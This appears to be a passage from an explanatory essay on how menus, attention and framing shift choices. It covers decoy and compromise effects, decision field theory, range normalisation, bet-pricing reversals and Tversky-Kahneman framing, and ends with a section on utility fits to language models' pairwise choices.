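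Their alternative is a *maximal lottery*, which picks an answer at random using a set of probabilities that no other set beats on average in majority votes. In this example the lottery always picks blue, with or without green, because blue beats each of the others by three votes to two. They prove that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates a maximal lottery, and in their experiments this method was more robust to irrelevant alternatives than standard RLHF.

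### Three principles called IIA

The colour example involves a principle from the economist Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting. Like Luce's axiom, the principle is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce's axiom concerns how the choice probabilities of one agent, or one population, behave as the menu changes. Arrow's principle applies to a rule that combines several people's rankings, and requires the group's ranking of a and b to depend only on how each person ranks a against b. A reward model can satisfy Luce's axiom and violate Arrow's principle. Its softmax keeps the odds between red and blue the same on every menu, but the scores that red and blue get from training depend on how people rank green.

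The forager shows the same difference if we treat its values as two voters. At equal weights, it prefers A to B by 11 to 10. If A's food score falls from 8 to 6, it prefers B by 10 to 9. A still scores higher on food and B on safety, so this reversal violates Arrow's principle. That is hardly a fault, because a weighted sum is meant to reflect how far apart the options score on each value, as well as which scores higher. The forager still satisfies Luce's axiom if its weights are fixed and it chooses by softmax.

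The mathematician John Nash used a third principle with the same name in his theory of bargaining. If two parties would agree on an outcome, they should still agree on it when other outcomes become unavailable, as long as what each gets without an agreement stays the same. This principle involves no probabilities. An agent that always takes the option with the highest total at fixed weights satisfies the equivalent requirement for a single chooser, because removing options with lower totals doesn't change which total is highest. The forager whose weights depend on the menu violates this requirement, because it chooses B when A, B and C are available but chooses A once C is gone.

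## How do attention-based models explain human choice?

Adding an option often changes how people choose between the options they already had. Psychologists and marketing researchers have documented three such effects, usually by describing a few products on two attributes, such as price and quality, and then adding another. Many explanations of these effects involve attention. A shopper who attends more to price gives it more weight, and what the shopper attends to may depend on the available options or change from moment to moment.

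### Three effects of adding an option

In the *similarity effect*, a new option takes more choices from similar options than from dissimilar ones. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, illustrate it with two cars. Car A has higher quality, and car B is cheaper to run. If a second high-quality car, S, goes on sale, it takes buyers mainly from A, just as the blue bus in the previous section took trips mainly from the red one. B can then become the most popular car even if A was more popular before.

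The psychologist Amos Tversky explained this in 1972 with a rule called *elimination by aspects*. The chooser considers one attribute at a time and discards every option that falls short on it, until only one remains. As *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* explains, similar options tend to survive or drop out together, so they split the choices that go to the pair. A dissimilar option is chosen less often than the similar pair combined, but its share isn't split with another option.

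Elimination by aspects satisfies regularity, so it can't explain the *attraction effect*, in which adding an option that is worse than only one of two others raises the share of people who choose the one that beats it. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) demonstrated this with 153 business students in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. In one of their examples, the target is a six-pack of beer that costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50, and the competitor costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. The decoy also costs $1.80 but has a rating of only 40, so nobody has a reason to buy it instead of the target, although it is still cheaper than the competitor.

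Across six kinds of product, adding a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. The target's share rose in 18 of the 24 combinations of product and decoy, and students chose the decoy only about 2% of the time. The effect was weaker when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share fell from 56% to 53%, perhaps because many students repeated their earlier answers.

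In the *compromise effect*, an option becomes more popular when adding a more extreme option makes it the middle one. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) tested this with 372 students and five kinds of product. An option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option, and the difference was statistically significant in 9 of 11 cases.

In one of these tests, students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours and had a 2% chance of corroding, and one that lasted 14 hours and had a 4% chance. Some also saw a third battery that was unavailable. When the third battery lasted 10 hours and never corroded, 66% chose the 12-hour battery. When it lasted 16 hours and had a 6% chance of corroding, only 40% did. The third battery couldn't take choices from the other two, so substitution didn't affect these figures.

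*Preference reversal in multiattribute choice* (2010), a later review of the field, describes capturing all three effects at once as a major challenge. This is difficult because adding a car similar to A makes people less likely to choose A if the new car is about as good, but more likely to choose A if it is slightly worse.

### Attention that moves from one attribute to another

Decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend introduced in 1993, treats a choice as a process that takes time. Roe and colleagues extended it to menus with more than two options. A car buyer might think about quality for a while, then about running costs, then about quality again. At each moment, one attribute has a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. The buyer compares each option with the average of the others on that attribute, which gives the option a momentary advantage or disadvantage:

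V_a(t) = Σ_i w_i(t) · [v_i(a) − average of v_i over the other options]

These comparisons accumulate into a preference for each option, P_a. In our notation, the update rule is

P_a(t + 1) = m · P_a(t) − Σ_{b≠a} k_ab · P_b(t) + V_a(t + 1)

m sets how much of the buyer's old preference carries over. k_ab sets how strongly options a and b inhibit each other, and it is larger for options with similar attributes. Roe and colleagues mostly used 0.94 for m, and they mostly set k_ab to 0.025 for similar options and 0.001 for very different ones. The buyer chooses either the option with the highest preference at a deadline or the first one whose preference reaches a threshold.

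Without memory, inhibition or changes in attention, the model ranks options in the same order as an ordinary weighted sum. Each of the three effects requires at least one of them.

Shifts in attention are enough to produce the similarity effect. When the buyer thinks about quality, A and S both gain and B loses. When the buyer thinks about running costs, B gains and the other two lose. A and S therefore split the choices made when attention is on quality. In a simulation where A was chosen 55% of the time and B 45%, adding S reduced A's share to 33% but B's only to 43%. Inhibition weakens this effect.

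The attraction effect depends on inhibition. We can see how by replacing the forager's site C with one that has food 7 and safety 0. The new C is worse than A in both food and safety, but it has more food than B.

| | Food | Safety | Advantage when attending to food | Advantage when attending to safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 8 | 3 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| Site B | 3 | 7 | −4.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
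| Site C | 7 | 0 | 1.5 | −5 | −1.75 |

If the forager divides its attention equally, its preference for C becomes negative. Inhibition multiplies that negative preference by another negative number, which raises the preference for A. B is too different from C to benefit much. With the settings above, the average preferences settle at about 40 for A and 8 for B. Without inhibition between A and C, A would settle at about 21 and B would still settle at about 8.

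In Roe and colleagues' simulations, a decoy raised the target's share from 55% to 65%. With no inhibition, the decoy had no effect.

The compromise effect also requires inhibition, but for a different reason. All the options are equally good on average, so none gets a lasting boost, and to win, an option has to be ahead of both rivals at the same time. The middle option and each extreme inhibit each other, so when the middle option is up, both extremes tend to be down. An extreme option is more likely to be ahead of one rival and behind the other. In one simulation where every pair was evenly matched, the middle option got 48% of the choices and the extremes got 27% and 25%.

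So weights that change from moment to moment explain only one of the effects in this model. The chances of attending to each attribute are the same on every menu, and the attraction effect comes from interactions between options. This agrees with the previous section's result that, under a mixture of fixed utility functions, adding an option can't raise another option's share.

The model predicts that moving a decoy further from the target should weaken the attraction effect, as earlier experiments had found. It also predicts that gradually making a competitive option worse should turn a similarity effect into an attraction effect. When Roe and colleagues lowered car S's running-cost rating in steps from 0.85 to 0.55, A's share rose from 33% to 61%, while B's fell only from 43% to 38%. A 1983 experiment by Huber and Puto had shown much the same pattern. The model also implies that the compromise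 option's lead grows as people deliberate, so time pressure should reduce it.

However, Roe and colleagues set the inhibition by hand to suit the distances between options, which makes it easier to reproduce known results. They did show that all three effects occurred together across much of the range of inhibition and noise levels they tried.

The same approach can describe how people choose among many options. Earlier experiments had found that people look at a smaller share of the information when there are more options. Roe and colleagues added a lower threshold at which the chooser rejects an option, and moved it closer to zero when there were more options. With 12 options, the simulated choosers rejected eight on average after considering only two of the 12 attributes. The other attributes had no influence on those rejections, even though the choosers might have cared about them.

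### Weights that depend on the menu

Economists have developed simpler models in which the menu sets the weights directly, without any deliberation over time. Several use the *range* of each value, which is the gap between its highest and lowest scores on the menu:

S(a, M) = Σ_i g(Δ_i(M)) · v_i(a)

Here Δ_i(M) is the range of value i on menu M, and g turns this range into a weight.

In the focusing model, which Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl proposed in 2013, a value gets more weight when its range across the options is wider, because people notice attributes on which their options differ greatly. In the relative thinking model, which Benjamin Bushong, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein published in 2021, a wider range gives a value less weight, because a given difference seems smaller when the range is large. The weight must fall slowly enough that the weight times the range still increases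 as the range widens. *Range normalisation*, where the weight is one over the range, is the limiting case in which this product stays constant.

Salience theory, as Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer applied it to consumer choice in 2013, compares each option with the menu's average. A common measure of how much a score x stands out from the average x̄ is

|x − x̄| / (x + x̄)

When evaluating an option, the chooser gives more weight to the attribute on which that option stands out most. The weights can therefore differ between options on the same menu, which the forager's formula doesn't allow.

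We can apply all these rules to the three sites. Adding C leaves the range for food at 5 but raises the range for safety from 4 to 7.

| Rule | Totals for A and B alone | Totals after adding C |
|---|---|---|
| Focusing: weight equals the range | A 52, B 43 | A 61, B 64, C 35 |
| Relative thinking: weight is one over the square root of the range | A 5.08, B 4.84 | A 4.71, B 3.99, C 3.13 |
| Range normalisation: weight is one over the range | A 2.35, B 2.35 | A 2.03, B 1.60, C 1.40 |
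| Salience: the attribute that stands out counts double | A 14, B 13 | A 19, B 17, C 7 |

Under focusing, adding C makes the forager switch from A to B. C is so dangerous that the forager gives safety more weight, which favors B, the safer site. This is the opposite of the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is worse than A, as C is, makes the forager more likely to choose A.

Under range normalisation, A and B tie when they are the only options. Any two sites that each win on one value will tie, because each leads by the whole range on the value where it wins, and the whole range always counts as 1. When C is added, A's lead on food still counts as 1, but B's lead on safety counts as only 4/7. A now beats B, which is the attraction effect. The less extreme version of relative thinking avoids the odd result that all such pairs tie, and it also increases A's lead.

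Salience produces a similar result through a different mechanism. With only two sites, each site's weak attribute stands out. Adding C lowers the average safety, so A then stands out for its food and B for its safety. A gains slightly more from this change, though B could gain more with different numbers.

Two sensible ideas about attention therefore give opposite predictions for the same menu. Knowing that people pay attention to large differences helps only if we also know whether that attention makes a typical difference count for more or for less. Focusing could avoid its prediction here if people discarded dominated options before weighing the rest, but then C would have no effect, and the attraction effect would still need another explanation.

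### What the founding experiments imply about ranges

Huber and colleagues had already suggested that a decoy could work by making the competitor's advantage look smaller. In their beer example, the competitor is 20 points better than the target, which might seem less impressive when a decoy widens the range of ratings to 30 points. To test this, they placed decoys in four positions. The gains below are averages over all six kinds of product.

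| Decoy (price, quality) | Price range | Quality range | Average gain for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.80 | 20 | – |
| $1.80, 40 | $0.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| $1.80, 30 | $0.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| $2.20, 40 | $0.80 | 30 | 8 points |
| $2.20, 50 | $0.80 | 20 | 4 points |

If relative thinking is right and only ranges matter, the decoy in the last row should have no effect, and its 4-point gain was not statistically significant. The decoys that widened the quality range helped the target, as relative thinking predicts and focusing doesn't. But widening the range from 30 to 40 points should have increased the gain, and it didn't. The first and third decoys should also have had equal effects, because they produce the same ranges. The difference between 13 and 8 points wasn't statistically significant, so this is weaker evidence against the range-based account. Huber and colleagues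 suggest that people may find it harder to notice that a decoy is worse when they have to compare it on both attributes.

Decision field theory explains part of this pattern by distance. The decoy in the last row is closer to the competitor than the other decoys are, so the competitor should also get some of the boost.

The compromise effect is harder for range-based weights to explain. In Simonson's battery test, the two available batteries differed by 2 hours and 2 percentage points of corrosion risk. Adding either of the unavailable batteries to the menu doubled both ranges. Both weights therefore double if they equal the ranges, or halve if they equal one over the ranges. Their ratio stays the same either way, so the preferred battery should too. Yet the 12-hour battery's share was 66% with one extra battery and 40% with the other. The television sets in the same study also lay on a straight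 line, so the same reasoning applies to them. A range rule could explain the shift if the scores curved, so that an extra hour is worth less to someone who already has many, but curvature alone could not, because it would apply equally to both menus.

Something else must make the middle option attractive. It could be inhibition between similar options, a dislike of extremes, or something like a bargain between the attributes, which a later section examines.

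Simonson favoured an explanation based on reasons. A shopper who can't decide whether price or quality matters more may look for a choice that is easy to defend, such as a product that beats another on both. A middle option is a safe choice when other people's tastes are unknown. To test this, he told some students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for justifications. The attraction effect was stronger in this group. Replacing a decoy worse than a product's rival with one worse than the product itself raised the product's share by about 17 points more, on average, than it did among students whose choices were confidential. The compromise effect was also stronger in a pilot study, but the difference in the main study was small and not statistically significant.

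A person following such a rule may not have changed the weights on price and quality. Being easy to justify could be a further value that depends on the menu, like the politeness of the guest who won't take the largest slice of cake. Huber and colleagues also mention the possibility that people assume every product on the menu is popular with someone and treat the decoy as information about other people's tastes, which wouldn't involve changing weights either.

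### When the attraction effect disappears

Most of the classic demonstrations described options with numbers, such as a toaster oven rated 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. Later researchers found that the effect typically disappeared when people experienced the product, for example by tasting a drink, or when a picture replaced even one of the numbers, such as a photo of a hotel room instead of a quality rating. They argued that pictures and tastes don't allow the easy comparisons that drive the effect, and they questioned whether it matters much in practice.

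This is a serious problem for using the effect to predict sales. It is less of a problem for the general claim that menus affect choice, because other evidence shows that the effect isn't just a result of meaningless ratings. Simonson describes two studies in which people chose between gambles and then played one of the gambles they had selected for money. Both found an attraction effect, even though cash and probabilities are familiar and the participants had a reason to choose carefully. In another study Simonson discusses, explaining the ratings more fully weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it.

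All three effects have also appeared in perceptual tasks, where people judge simple images rather than express preferences. This counts against explanations that depend on people disliking losses more than they like gains, and shows that the effects can occur without numbers. But many real choices involve neither numbers nor pictures. Hadar, Danziger and Hertwig give the example of choosing a grocer based on past experience of how often it offered discounts and how large they were.

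Changing where the options appear on a screen can also remove the effects or reverse them. This is hard to explain with a model in which the attribute values alone determine the weights and the inhibition, because moving an option changes neither its price nor its quality.

Some newer models try to explain this by the comparisons people make. In one, people spend more time comparing similar options, which is enough to produce all three effects in simulations. If the layout leads people to compare different pairs, the effects can change. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* also assumes that people evaluate similar options more often, but adds that they tend to ignore small differences. A car therefore wins few comparisons against a nearly identical one, which produces the similarity effect without elimination by aspects.

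These models differ in what attention selects. In decision field theory, it selects an attribute, so it works like a weight on a value. In a model of pairwise comparisons, it can also determine which options the chooser compares. A shopper could keep the same weights on price and quality and still choose differently because the layout made one comparison more likely.

### Do valuable distractors change the odds?

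An option may also draw attention because it is valuable, even when the chooser can't have it. Researchers have tested this by asking people to choose the better of two options while a third, the *distractor*, is visible but can't be chosen. These experiments test whether the distractor's overall value affects the choice between the other two, and usually aren't designed to create an attraction or compromise effect.

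One theory predicts that it does because of *divisive normalisation*, a process first observed in the senses. As *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* describes it, Louie and colleagues proposed that the brain divides each option's value by a weighted sum of the values that appear with it:

encoded value of a = V(a) / Σ_b k_b · V(b)

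If all the k_b are 1 and the sum includes the option itself, the forager's totals of 11 for A and 10 for B become 0.524 and 0.476 at equal weights. Adding site C, which has a total of 7, reduces them to 0.393 and 0.357 and shrinks A's lead by a quarter. If the forager chooses by softmax, this moves the odds between A and B closer to even, as raising the temperature by a third would. The change in odds violates Luce's axiom, but the preferred site can't change.

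Range normalisation rescales each value separately, so it can change the trade-off between food and safety. The version of divisive normalisation above doesn't change that trade-off, because it divides both sites' totals by the same number.

Some experiments suggest that a more valuable distractor makes people worse at picking the better option, as divisive normalisation predicts, while others suggest that it makes them better. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* reports a failed attempt to replicate an earlier finding of improvement. The new results initially seemed to favour divisive normalisation, but they provided only weak evidence that the distractor changed the relative chances of choosing the two available options.

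Its preferred explanation is that valuable things capture attention even when they are irrelevant. A valuable distractor leaves people with less attention for the choice, so they respond more slowly, miss the deadline more often, and sometimes pick the distractor by mistake. But the odds between the other two options stay the same, as Luce's axiom requires. So a distractor can attract attention and impair performance without changing the relative weight of anything the chooser cares about.

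The disagreement may partly arise because distractors affect choice through more than one process. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* reports both harmful effects consistent with divisive normalisation and helpful effects of valuable distractors in datasets from three sites. The dominant effect may then depend on the values used in an experiment, and averaging over those values could hide both effects.

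Evidence from learning tasks is less favourable to divisive normalisation. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* finds that it poorly describes how people represent the value of options when they learn those values from rewards. There is also little evidence of it in the brain areas most closely associated with value, although it may operate in areas that handle perception and attention, such as the parietal cortex. The stimulation experiment is consistent with this possibility, because stimulating part of the parietal cortex disrupted the harmful effects of distractors.

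## When does a shift of weight reverse a preference?

The decoys and distractors in the previous section changed which options people could see. Choices can also change when the options stay the same and only the wording or the way of asking differs. If a new wording works by shifting the weights, we can calculate which choices it could reverse.

### The condition for a reversal

Suppose option a beats option b by d_1 points on value 1, and b beats a by d_2 points on value 2. With positive weights, the agent prefers a when w_1 · d_1 > w_2 · d_2, or

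w_2 / w_1 < d_1 / d_2

The wording can change only the left-hand side, because the options fix the right. The preference reverses if the ratio of the weights moves past d_1/d_2, which is 5/4 = 1.25 for the forager's sites A and B. If a new wording raised the ratio from 1 to 1.2, the forager would still choose A. If a were better than b on both values, no positive weights could make the agent prefer b.

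A shift of weight should therefore leave a recognisable pattern. If one wording sets the forager's ratio to 1 and another sets it to 2, the preference reverses only for pairs of sites where d_1/d_2 lies between 1 and 2, and always towards the safer site.

Under softmax, the change is gradual. As the weight on safety rises from 1 to 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2, the probability of choosing A falls from 0.73 to 0.55, 0.45, 0.27 and 0.05. It makes sense to call this a reversal when the probability crosses one half. A fall from 0.73 to 0.55 is a framing effect, but more noise alone could produce it. More noise can't move a single chooser's probability past one half, but it can change the majority choice in a group if the people on one side have much weaker preferences than those on the other.

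A single changed choice is weak evidence that an agent's weights have shifted. A forager with fixed weights of (1, 1) that chooses twice picks different sites 39% of the time, switching from A to B as often as from B to A. If its weights are (1, 2) the second time, it switches from A to B 70% of the time and from B to A only 1% of the time. So the imbalance between the two directions is better evidence of a shift than the number of switches.

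### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) reported a large imbalance of this kind in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. Each pair of bets had a "P bet", which offered a high probability of a modest win, and a "$ bet", which offered a lower probability of a larger one. In one pair, the P bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the $ bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values were almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. People first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately.

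| Experiment | People | Price requested | Chose P bet, priced $ bet higher | Chose $ bet, priced P bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 173 | Lowest selling price, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| II | 66 | Highest buying price, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| III | 14 | Lowest selling price, real bets | 32.1% | 4.8% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 people priced the $ bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. They rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't indifferent. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested a model in which each person has one true preference but makes mistakes at different rates when choosing and when pricing. No error rates could make the model fit the results of any of the three experiments.

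We can write this as a shift of weight if we ignore the small losses and take logarithms, which turn the product of probability and winnings into a sum. The P bet is three times as likely to win, and the $ bet pays four times as much. The P bet is therefore preferred if the weight on probability is more than ln 4/ln 3, or about 1.26, times the weight on winnings. People would reverse their preference if this ratio of weights was above 1.26 when they chose between the bets and below it when they set a price on each.

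The second experiment gives more direct evidence that the weights differ between choosing and pricing. Across its 49 pairs, people chose the P bet more often when the $ bet had the larger possible loss (a correlation of 0.82), but this didn't affect their prices for the two bets differently. The ratio of the two wins affected the prices (0.55) but not the choices (−0.03). A curved utility function for money couldn't explain this, because the same curve should apply to both tasks.

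Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, propose more generally that an attribute gets more weight when it matches the scale of the answer, an effect they also found in predictions of market values and course grades. Winnings and prices are both in dollars, so winnings should count for more in a price than in a choice. People also look more at the amounts when they set prices and more at the probabilities when they choose.

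Buying prices need some caution because standard theory allows some reversals between them and choices. Someone who pays for a bet ends up with less money, whatever the outcome, than someone who gets it free. The theory allows no reversals between selling prices and choices, yet these were more common. In the first experiment, people asked for an average of $3.56 more than the expected value of the $ bets.

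Economists first suspected that the experiments were at fault. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott describe experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The effect persisted when they changed the method. They found that real payoffs made it stronger, although later modelling casts doubt on the measure they used to show this. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by a combination of how the questions are asked and randomness in choice, so a shift of weight may not be needed to explain every reversal.

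### Choosing and matching

People can also express a preference by *matching*, or filling in the number that would make two options equally good. Suppose we hide site B's safety score and ask a human forager what it would have to be for B to equal A. If the weight on food is 1 and the weight on safety is w, the answer is 3 + 5/w, which is 8 at equal weights and 5.5 when safety counts double. B's real score is 7, so answering 8 implies a preference for A, and answering 5.5 implies a preference for B. A forager who answered 8 and then chose B would have given safety more weight in the choice than in the matching.

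Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a reprint of their 1988 paper, argue that people systematically change the weights they give to attributes depending on the task. The most prominent attribute counts for more in choosing than in matching, which psychologists call the *prominence effect*. It differs from the scale effect in the betting experiments because the attribute gains weight from its importance to the person.

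A later study, *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, extended the result to other ways of asking people what they prefer. People more often favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute when they made choices or judged the strength of their preferences than when they matched options or gave monetary values. Rating the options produced an intermediate result.

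That study favours an explanation based on strategy. Choice is a qualitative task, so it suits a qualitative rule such as "take the one that is better on what matters most", whereas matching requires people to work out how much of one attribute is worth a given amount of the other. If people do switch to such a rule when choosing, a shift of weight only approximates what they do. For example, if safety matters most, the rule always selects the safer option, even if it is only slightly safer, whereas a weighted sum would favour the other option if its advantage in food were large enough.

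### Gains and losses

The best-known framing experiment doesn't fit the weighted sum so easily. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same programs, described as 400 people dying for certain or a two-thirds chance that 600 would die. Only 22% chose the certain option. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half the students would have given different answers to the two versions.

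The programs don't trade lives against anything else, and both save 200 people on average. If people scored outcomes in proportion to the number of lives, the programs would tie under either wording, whatever the weight on lives. Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with a curved value function that measures gains and losses from a reference point. The wording moves the reference point, so the outcomes look like gains in one version and losses in the other.

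Square roots give a simple illustration. As gains, saving 200 people scores √200 = 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 scores √600/3 = 8.2, so the certain option wins. As losses, 400 certain deaths score −√400 = −20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths scores −16.3, so the gamble wins. The wording has changed the scores v_i(a), which the forager's formula keeps fixed. (Tversky and Kahneman also use "decision weights", but these multiply outcomes according to their probability and don't change with the wording.)

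*Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (Chang 2026) offers another explanation that involves no curve. People always prefer 600 survivors to 200, and 200 to none, but the wording changes which outcomes they compare. They compare the two programs' worst outcomes when the wording is about survival and the best outcomes when it is about death. Chang proves that this kind of switch can't be reduced to a change in preferences between outcomes.

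This could count as a shift of weight if we treat the worst case and the best case as two values. The certain program scores 200 on both, and the gamble scores 0 and 600. The gamble has the higher weighted total when the best case has more than half the weight of the worst case. So whether changing weights can explain a framing effect depends partly on what we count as a value. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether people use a curve or this kind of comparison.

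Wording can also change which probabilities people consider. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, players had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they would get either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74% chose the certain $30. Another group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The overall odds were the same, but only 42% chose the $30. The first group seem to have ignored the first stage and treated the $30 as certain.

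People can even end up with something worse in every respect. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions at once. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. The 73% who chose both the sure gain and the risky loss ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When another group of 86 students saw the two combinations, all of them chose the better one. Positive weights prevent an agent from choosing a dominated option only if the agent compares the options as wholes.

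### What remains the same in every frame

A frame can also favour an option directly. Salant and Rubinstein describe a chooser that adds a bonus to the default option. Site C, with food 2 and safety 5, scores 7 at equal weights, three points below B. If C were the default and had a bonus of 4, the forager would choose it over B. No shift between positive weights could produce that choice, because B has more food and more safety.

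Salant and Rubinstein also ask what an observer who doesn't know the frame could conclude from seeing the agent sometimes choose A and sometimes B. A single ranking, which may leave some pairs of options unranked, can explain such choices if two conditions hold. Each frame must trigger its own ordering, and if the agent chooses x from each of two menus, possibly in different frames, there must also be a frame in which it chooses x from the two menus combined.

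Shifting weights can break this condition. Site M, halfway between A and B, beats B by 10.5 to 10 at weights (1, 1) and beats A by 15.5 to 14 at weights (1, 2). But as we saw earlier, M never comes first when all three sites are available. No single ranking, even one with gaps, can account for these results.

We can still keep the comparisons that come out the same in every frame. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, say that an agent unambiguously chooses x over y if it never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions this relation has no cycles, and they propose using it to judge what is good for people without ever overruling their choices. For the forager, one site is unambiguously better than another if its total is higher at both the lowest and the highest ratio of weights that the frames can produce. So the relation ranks B above C but leaves A and B unranked.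 It ranks fewer pairs when the frames can shift the weights further.

Salant and Rubinstein have reservations about treating such a relation as a measure of wellbeing, because what people choose and what is good for them are separate questions. People's later behaviour sometimes helps to tell the two apart. In Salant and Siegel's *Contracts with Framing*, a seller's frame temporarily makes some attribute of a product more attractive. Once this wears off, buyers who paid too much return the product, which limits the seller's gain from framing.

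### When the frame carries information

Responding to wording isn't always a mistake. The forager whose weights depend on the predator should switch from A to B once it thinks a predator is more than 25% likely. Suppose it starts at 20%. A companion then calls B "the sheltered site", a description the companion uses twice as often when a predator is nearby. The odds of a predator double from 1:4 to 1:2, the probability rises to 33%, and the forager should go to B. If the companion instead picks the description by tossing a coin, the words carry no information and the forager should stay with A.

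We can test this by telling people how the wording was chosen, or by giving them beforehand any facts it might convey. If the effect remains, it probably isn't a response to information. Tversky and Kahneman partly did this in their disease problem by telling people to assume that the estimates were exact.

Some features carry no information but still matter to the chooser. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *The view from Manywhere*, define context much as Salant and Rubinstein define a frame. For example, a restaurant may sell more of a cake by putting it at the front of the buffet. But Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that economists usually decide what is relevant. They argue that people should instead learn what influences them and judge for themselves.

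Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment ended similarly, with interviews in which they explained the inconsistency to 11 of the 14 participants. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after seeing how someone could use their answers to take points from them repeatedly. The other two refused to change. One participant defended using "two different models" to choose and to set prices, and called them good enough for betting. Most of those interviewed seem to have regarded their reversals as mistakes once they understood them, though the interviewers were pressing them to do so.

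### Preferences that people construct

Bernheim has suggested that such reversals are common because people don't have a complete ranking in mind. In his account, they respond to many separate aspects of their experience and combine these only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. Unless they have a rule of thumb, they weigh everything afresh, and the weights may depend on the context. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants described something like this, explaining that a bet's worth had changed because there was nothing to compare it with.

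In an online discussion, a reader suggested that shard theory might be a derivation of Bernheim's framework from first principles. A shard theorist agreed that the two have much in common. In both, people have no hidden "true" utility function, and context plays a central role, as frames in Bernheim's framework and as the situations that activate shards in shard theory. But Bernheim's framework is used to find contexts in which people make reasonably well-informed decisions, and to infer their preferences from those decisions. Shard theory is meant to predict which circuits will form, given a learner's starting point and rewards, and then what the learner will choose.

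Shard theory could therefore be a hypothesis about where context-dependent preferences come from. The betting experiments don't test that hypothesis. People could weigh winnings more heavily when pricing a bet because past rewards built separate shards, or just because they start from a convenient number and adjust it. A better test would be to vary what a learner is rewarded for and check whether its preference reversals change as the theory predicts.

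## Do language models show these effects?

Language models are convenient subjects for experiments on how the weights on an agent's values change with the situation. A researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times without it remembering its earlier answers, and can sometimes read the probability of each answer directly. Researchers have adapted many classic choice experiments for language models, and the models' answers often change with the options offered, the wording and the way of asking.

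A model's answer can change without any shift in the weights on its values. If the model was close to indifferent, chance or the order of the options may have determined its answer. The new wording may also have contained new information, in which case a different answer could be sensible.

### One utility scale for many outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a *Thurstonian* utility function, which assumes that the chooser draws a utility for each outcome from a bell curve and picks the outcome with the higher draw. If outcome x has mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), then

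P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x's mean is one unit higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, x wins 84% of the time. The rule is much like softmax for two options, except that some outcomes can be noisier than others.

The fitted utilities predicted choices better in larger models, and the largest models' preferences formed cycles in under 1% of sampled triples. Some of the utilities were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten lives in the United States.

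Finding a utility function that fits a model's choices is a fairly weak test if the questions are all asked the same way, however. Even the forager with shifting weights would pass, since its choices fit a utility function whenever the context stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues also ran a harder test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in which they changed the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities correlated highly across all these versions, which is good evidence that trivial changes don't cause large shifts in the weights. But a correlation across many outcomes can stay high even when outcomes with similar utilities switch order, and those are the preferences a small shift would reverse.

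Combining the two orders can also hide an order effect. A model that always picked the first option would choose each outcome half the time, so it would appear indifferent in the fit.

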